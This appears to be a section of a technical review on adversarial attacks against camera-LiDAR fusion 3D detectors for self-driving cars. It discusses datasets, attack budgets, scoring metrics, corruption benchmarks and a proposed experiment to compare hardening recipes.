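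In Ding and colleagues' test, heavy simulated snow on the cameras lowered BEVFusion's mAP only from 68.5% to 63.0%, whereas Zhu and colleagues' one-level PGD attack lowered it to 30.7%. A router that has learned to give less weight to snowy images won't necessarily do the same for images altered that slightly. The router is also part of the network, so an attacker can follow the gradient through it and choose pixel changes that keep its weight on the camera. Yang, Lin and colleagues trained and tested their odd-one-out network against this kind of attacker. An equivalent test of the 2026 networks would run PGD through the whole model, including the router.

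## How these choices are tested on driving datasets

Researchers usually test a hardened detector by altering recorded driving data. The dataset limits which attacks they can simulate, and the scoring rule determines which failures appear in the results.

### What each dataset allows

KITTI suits tests that pair one image with one point cloud. Its two forward-facing cameras let Yang, Lin and colleagues obtain a stereo depth map as their third input, and researchers can thin out its 64-beam LiDAR data, as Kim and Ghosh did. Its labels cover only the frontal view, so researchers can't use it to measure how an attack affects detections beside or behind the car.

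Waymo Open has five cameras, none facing backwards, and a denser LiDAR than nuScenes. Wang and colleagues used only the front camera, so they effectively treated Waymo as a larger and more varied KITTI. It is hard to compare sensors in 3D on Waymo because its metric matches boxes by overlap, and camera-only detectors rarely place a box accurately enough. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) lowered the required overlap to 0.3 for the camera-only detector DETR3D, which still scored only 16.2% mAP on vehicles.

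nuScenes is the best fit for bird's-eye-view fusion models. Its six cameras cover the full circle and overlap at the edges, so a sticker on one car can appear in two images at once. When Zhu and colleagues simulated such stickers on objects in the overlaps, covering 10% of each object, BEVFusion's NDS fell from 66.4% to 50.8% and TransFusion's from 66.8% to 62.8%. The dataset also marks night and rain. BEVFusion scored 68.5% mAP by day and 43.9% at night, so a team could check whether a detector that camera hardening has pushed towards its LiDAR copes better in the dark. The official split has 700 scenes for training and 150 for validation.

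Tu and colleagues also used XENITH, which gave them 77,818 vehicles to attack, compared with 12,284 from KITTI.

### Which comparisons exist

A full comparison would train one fusion model in five ways and test each version in five conditions. The table lists the datasets on which researchers have tested each combination with a camera-LiDAR fusion detector. A dash means there appears to be no published result.

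| Training | Clean data | Camera attack | LiDAR attack | Both, independently | One object seen by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | KITTI, Waymo, nuScenes, XENITH | KITTI, Waymo, nuScenes | KITTI, Waymo, nuScenes | nuScenes | KITTI, nuScenes, XENITH |
| Camera only | KITTI, Waymo | KITTI, Waymo | KITTI, Waymo | – | – |
| LiDAR only | KITTI, Waymo | KITTI, Waymo | KITTI, Waymo | – | – |
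| Joint | KITTI, XENITH | KITTI, Waymo | KITTI, Waymo | KITTI, random noise only | XENITH |
| Worst single source | KITTI | KITTI, nearest match | KITTI, nearest match | KITTI, random noise only | – |

Seven of the 25 cells have no result from a deliberate attack. The two "nearest match" cells come from Yang, Lin and colleagues, who gave the detector a third input and trained on the sum of the single-source losses instead of the largest one.

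The column for independent attacks on both sensors has the fewest results. The only one under deliberate attack is Zhu's test of unhardened models. Joint adversarial training prepares a detector for this kind of attack, but nobody appears to have measured how well that defense works on driving data. The camera-radar literature has the same gap, since Zhou and colleagues excluded simultaneous attacks.

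nuScenes appears only in the top row. All the evidence on hardened fusion models therefore comes from detectors older than BEVFusion. Wang's team also supplied results for nine of the 11 filled cells in the camera-only, LiDAR-only and joint rows.

Researchers keep publishing new attacks. In their review, Li and colleagues describe 3D-printed objects from 2021 that evaded every fusion detector tested, a 2022 LiDAR spoofing method that fooled all eight algorithms tested, and a 2024 object aimed at camera, LiDAR and radar together. The newest defence in their table for fusion detectors, by El-Fatyany (2026), screens inputs while the detector runs and does not retrain it.

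### How much 202 frames can settle

Wang and colleagues tested on 202 Waymo frames and attacked 118 KITTI frames. To see how much chance could matter, suppose a test asks one yes-or-no question per frame, such as whether the detector found the nearest car. If the true success rate is $p$ and the frames are independent, the standard error over $n$ frames is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At $p = 0.5$, the standard error of a proportion is 3.5 percentage points for the 202 Waymo frames and 4.6 for the 118 KITTI frames. The usual 95% ranges are ±6.9 and ±9.0 points, respectively.

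These figures are only a guide, because mAP is not a simple proportion. Most frames contain several objects, which reduces the error, but by less than the same number of independent objects would, because objects in one frame share the same light and weather. Testing every detector on the same frames also cancels some of the error in the differences between their scores.

The largest effects are well outside this range. For example, camera hardening cut early fusion's clean mAP on Waymo by 16 points. The slight gains from joint training are harder to distinguish from error. On clean KITTI data, joint training beat the better single-sensor version by at most 1.3 points. By this formula, even a test on 3,721 frames, the size of the KITTI split that Wang's team worked from, would have an error of ±1.6 points.

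Taking more frames from the same scenes helps less than the formula implies, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Wang's team avoided this by taking one frame from each Waymo validation sequence, which gave 202 different scenes. The nuScenes validation set has many more frames but only 150 scenes. A fair error estimate would resample whole scenes by drawing 150 at random with replacement, recomputing the difference between two detectors, and reporting the spread over a thousand such draws.

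### One training run per recipe

Two training runs with the same setup start from different random numbers and end with different weights. Resampling frames or scenes doesn't measure this variation. Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs, and Kim and Ghosh's confidence intervals don't cover the variation either.

Pan and Yao's image-classification results give a rough idea of how many runs a comparison needs. They found a standard deviation of 5.3 points for single-step training, so it would take about nine runs of each recipe to distinguish a five-point gap from chance. For PGD training they found a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so one or two runs would be enough. Detectors may vary more or less than classifiers, and nobody seems to have measured that variation for fusion models.

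### Budgets and attack strength

Pixels and points have no common scale, and each team has handled this differently. Wang and colleagues set separate budgets, in brightness for pixels and in metres for points. Yang, Lin and colleagues treated depth maps as images and gave every input the same budget of 16/256. If a depth map covered 80 metres, that budget would let the attacker change a depth by up to 5 metres, far more than any small shift of the points.

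The sensor's accuracy gives a rough reference for judging LiDAR budgets. The unit on the nuScenes cars is accurate to about 2 centimetres, so a 30-centimetre shift is 15 times its normal error. No similar reference links a LiDAR shift to a change in image brightness, so a result at one pair of budgets is weak evidence about another pair. Zhu's grid of four image budgets by four LiDAR budgets is a better format than a single pair because it shows where the ranking of two detectors changes.

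A weak attack makes any detector look robust, and Wang's results give reason to suspect that the LiDAR attack was weak. When the team computed a LiDAR attack on one detector and applied it to another, it did as little damage as an attack computed on the target itself. An attacker with full access to a network should do better than one without it. The detectors may have barely used their LiDAR, or the sudden jumps in the depth map described earlier may have made the gradients misleading. A random search would help to tell these explanations apart. If thousands of random shifts within the same budget included a more damaging one than PGD found, the attack was at fault.

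In both training and testing, Wang and colleagues also attacked the part of the loss that penalises misplaced boxes. A detector can learn to resist that attack and still miss a car when a different attack lowers the car's confidence score. Testing with both attacks would take little extra work.

Several other studies, including SABER and *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, tested a hardened detector with an attack designed for the unhardened version. Yang, Lin and colleagues did better by recomputing each attack against the finished defence, then adding transferred attacks, targeted attacks and attacks on the features.

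### What counts as a detection

Wang's main experiments and those of Yang, Lin and colleagues scored 2D boxes on the image. This understates how much LiDAR attacks would affect a planner, which relies on a car's position on the road, because shifting a car's points by 30 centimetres hardly changes its outline in the image.

In 3D, the same shift can count as a miss on one dataset and a hit on another. Suppose an attack moves the predicted box for a car 4 metres long and 2 metres wide so that it sits 30 centimetres forwards and 30 centimetres sideways of the true box. The boxes share 6.29 of the 9.71 square metres they cover together, an overlap of 0.65. KITTI requires more than 0.7 for a car, so this is a miss. The centre has moved only 42 centimetres, so on nuScenes it is a hit at all four distance cut-offs, the strictest of which is 50 centimetres. An engineer testing hardening could therefore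 conclude from nuScenes that a LiDAR attack does nothing, or from KITTI that it hides the car.

Average scores can also understate dangerous failures. For example, 100 frames with ten labelled cars each, one of them directly ahead, contain 1,000 labelled cars. An attack that hides the car ahead in 30 frames lowers recall by only three points, but in those frames the planner receives no detection of the car it is most likely to hit.

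Tu and colleagues counted how often the detector missed the car under the rooftop object. Cui and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the detector's confidence in the cone fell from 0.3 or higher to below 0.3. By that measure, changing only the colours hid the cone from BEVFusion in 23% of placements, and changing the shape as well hid it in 81%. These rates depend on the cut-off. BEVFusion's average confidence in the cone with both changes was 0.180, so a planner that accepts detections down to 0.15 would still receive many of them.

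The result for a single object also depends on where the object is, so a result at one distance can't be extended to the vehicle's whole approach. An adversarial cone trained to work from several angles lowered the camera-only BEVFormer's confidence to 0.07 at 6.5 metres, but it was 0.60 at 10 metres.

### Natural corruption and deliberate attack

Many robustness benchmarks simulate faults and bad weather instead of attackers. The benchmark designer picks corruptions such as mud or noise in advance, applies them to every image, and averages the scores, whereas an attacker searches for the change that most harms one particular network. Corruption scores are easier to compare because they don't depend on a search, which can fail and make a detector look more robust than it is. However, they don't measure worst-case performance.

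Yu and colleagues built the most detailed corruption benchmark for camera-LiDAR fusion among the studies here. They simulated seven faults on nuScenes, one at a time. In two of them, the LiDAR covers only part of its usual 360-degree view or returns no points from some objects. In another two, cameras are missing or dirty. To simulate dirt, they photographed mud sprayed on a transparent film and pasted the spots onto the images. The other three faults are a frozen LiDAR frame, a frozen camera frame and a slightly misaligned camera.

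| Detector | Clean mAP | Average under LiDAR faults | Average under camera faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (LiDAR only) | 56.8% | 23.4% | – |
| DETR3D (camera only) | 34.9% | – | 17.6% |
| TransFusion | 66.9% | 29.4% | 65.7% |
| BEVFusion (Peking University version) | 67.9% | 31.6% | 66.1% |

With a camera fault, the two fusion models kept 97% or 98% of their scores, but with a LiDAR fault they kept less than half. The three fusion models that the team tested with no LiDAR points detected nothing. When the LiDAR covered only the front 120 degrees, a third of the circle, BEVFusion kept 31% of its score. It was apparently finding objects only where it had points, although the cameras still covered every direction. More recent designs that train with missing sensors, such as Cross Modal Transformer, were built to avoid this.

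In the corruption benchmark, TransFusion's weak sensor is the LiDAR, and camera faults lowered its score by barely a point. Under Zhu's PGD attack on the camera images, with a budget of one brightness level, the same design fell from 67.2% to 48.7%. These results are compatible because the network needs LiDAR to find objects, so losing it severely hurts detection, but image features also influence the output, and an attacker can use that influence to cause errors that mud does not.

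An engineer who chose which sensor to harden based on the corruption scores would pick the LiDAR and leave the camera vulnerable to attack. Conversely, a detector hardened against pixel attacks could still fail if its LiDAR cable came loose. Yu's team also fine-tuned models on the simulated faults, which improved their scores moderately but still left them well below the clean scores.

*Unity is Strength?* (2024) describes a benchmark that tests seven fusion models and five single-sensor models on five types of LiDAR corruption and six types of camera corruption, including the effects of physical sensor attacks. Including these effects makes the benchmark more relevant to security, though testing a fixed set of attacks still differs from searching for the worst one.

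### Are newer LiDAR detectors any harder to fool?

If leaderboards rank detectors only by clean mAP, designers have no reason to make them robust. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, from July 2026, examines whether detectors have also become more robust as their scores have risen over the years, and concludes that recent detectors are as vulnerable as older ones.

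The study includes an older and a newer detector for each of two designs, voxel-based and pillar-based. The table gives the percentage by which each attack lowered AP for cars on nuScenes.

| Detector | Clean mAP | Points added | Points shifted | Points removed | Internal features disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (older, voxels) | 58.0% | 3.9 | 65.5 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| FocalFormer3D (newer, voxels) | 70.5% | 7.8 | 38.9 | 20.6 | 17.5 |
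| PointPillars (older, pillars) | 35.9% | 85.4 | 10.0 | 25.9 | 8.6 |
| PillarNeSt (newer, pillars) | 66.9% | 32.2 | 20.2 | 24.6 | 8.0 |

For cars, these numbers favor the newer models more than the conclusion does. Under the most damaging attack on each detector, which is the one an attacker would choose, CenterPoint loses 65.5% of its AP and the newer FocalFormer3D loses 38.9%, while PointPillars loses 85.4% and the newer PillarNeSt loses 32.2%.

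The conclusion holds better for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. When points were shifted, CenterPoint lost 85.8% of its AP on these classes and FocalFormer3D lost 81.5%, only slightly less. Of the two pillar detectors, the newer PillarNeSt lost more under the worst attack (54.8%) than the older PointPillars (36.5%). These losses are relative, and PillarNeSt starts from nearly twice the overall mAP, so it may still find more pedestrians under attack than PointPillars.

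The choice of attacks also affects the results. The study deliberately includes at least one attack that targets a weakness of each detector, which is fair to the detectors but guarantees that each one looks fragile against some attack. A fifth attack, which needs no access to the network, typically reduced performance by less than 2.6%. The study concludes that the detectors are strongly robust to such attackers, although a single method is weak evidence for that.

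The paper's case against relying on mAP is stronger than its case against newer models. Attacks that shifted points were about as effective on objects within 20 metres of the car as on distant ones, even though nearby objects have many more points. Attacks also turned predicted boxes the wrong way round more than they moved or resized them. A planner uses a car's heading to predict where it will go next, so a detection with the wrong heading can be dangerous even when mAP counts it as correct. The paper calls for benchmarks that reward designs that improve robustness as well as accuracy, and recommends adding adversarial examples to training.

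The study covers LiDAR-only detectors, so its results are not direct evidence about fusion. An equivalent study of fusion models would need a separate score for each sensor, because a single robustness score could rise while the weaker sensor's score fell.

### An experiment that would settle the comparison

The missing comparison is feasible with public data and existing models. BEVFusion and DeepInteraction are the best detectors to test because Cui's cone exposed a different weak sensor in each. If adversarial training works by shifting reliance between sensors, the same training should affect the two detectors differently.

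Each detector would start from its published nuScenes weights and be trained in four separate runs, one for each kind of hardening in the table. A fifth run would be the clean-data control suggested earlier for Wang's detectors. In the hardening runs, half of the batches would be clean, and the attacks would use seven-step PGD to avoid the instability of single-step training. About 100 of the 700 training scenes should be set aside for choosing settings, so that the 150 validation scenes stay untouched until the end.

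The team would fix the camera budget, then find the LiDAR budget that lowers the unhardened detector's mAP by the same amount. Both attacks would then start with the same effect on mAP, although this doesn't make pixels and metres equivalent. The team should then repeat joint and worst-single-source training with the LiDAR budget doubled, to test whether joint training is as sensitive to the budgets in real detectors as it is in Kim and Ghosh's linear model.

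Every test attack would be computed anew against each trained detector, with at least 50 PGD steps, several random starts, and separate runs targeting box position and confidence. The object test would re-optimise Cui's cone for each hardened detector, place it in every LiDAR sweep, and repeat the test at several distances. It should also include an object on a car's roof, since failing to detect a car matters more than failing to detect a cone.

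Besides mAP, the team should report how often each detector finds the nearest vehicle within 20 metres, and what fraction of its clean score it keeps under attack. The team should also score a LiDAR-only version of each detector, which camera attacks can't affect. If a camera-hardened detector scores lower than its LiDAR-only version under camera attack, it would do better to ignore its cameras. Testing on Yu's seven faults would show whether hardening against attacks has made the detector worse at coping with ordinary failures.

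With three runs of each recipe, this makes 30 training runs before the repeats with the larger LiDAR budget. A batch attacked with seven steps, on one sensor or both at once, takes about eight times as much computing as a clean batch, and an attacked batch in worst-single-source training takes about 16 times as much. One epoch of hardening in all 30 runs would therefore take about as much computing as 140 ordinary epochs. That is a lot for a university group, but modest for a company that routinely trains such detectors.

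The results would be easiest to use if the team ranked the recipes by their lowest score under any attack, since an attacker can choose which sensor to target. If joint and worst-single-source training tied, joint training would make more sense because its attacks take half the computation. If camera-only hardening matched the clean-data control under LiDAR attacks in both detectors, the cross-channel externality that Wang and colleagues found would appear to come from their older detectors or their training schedule.
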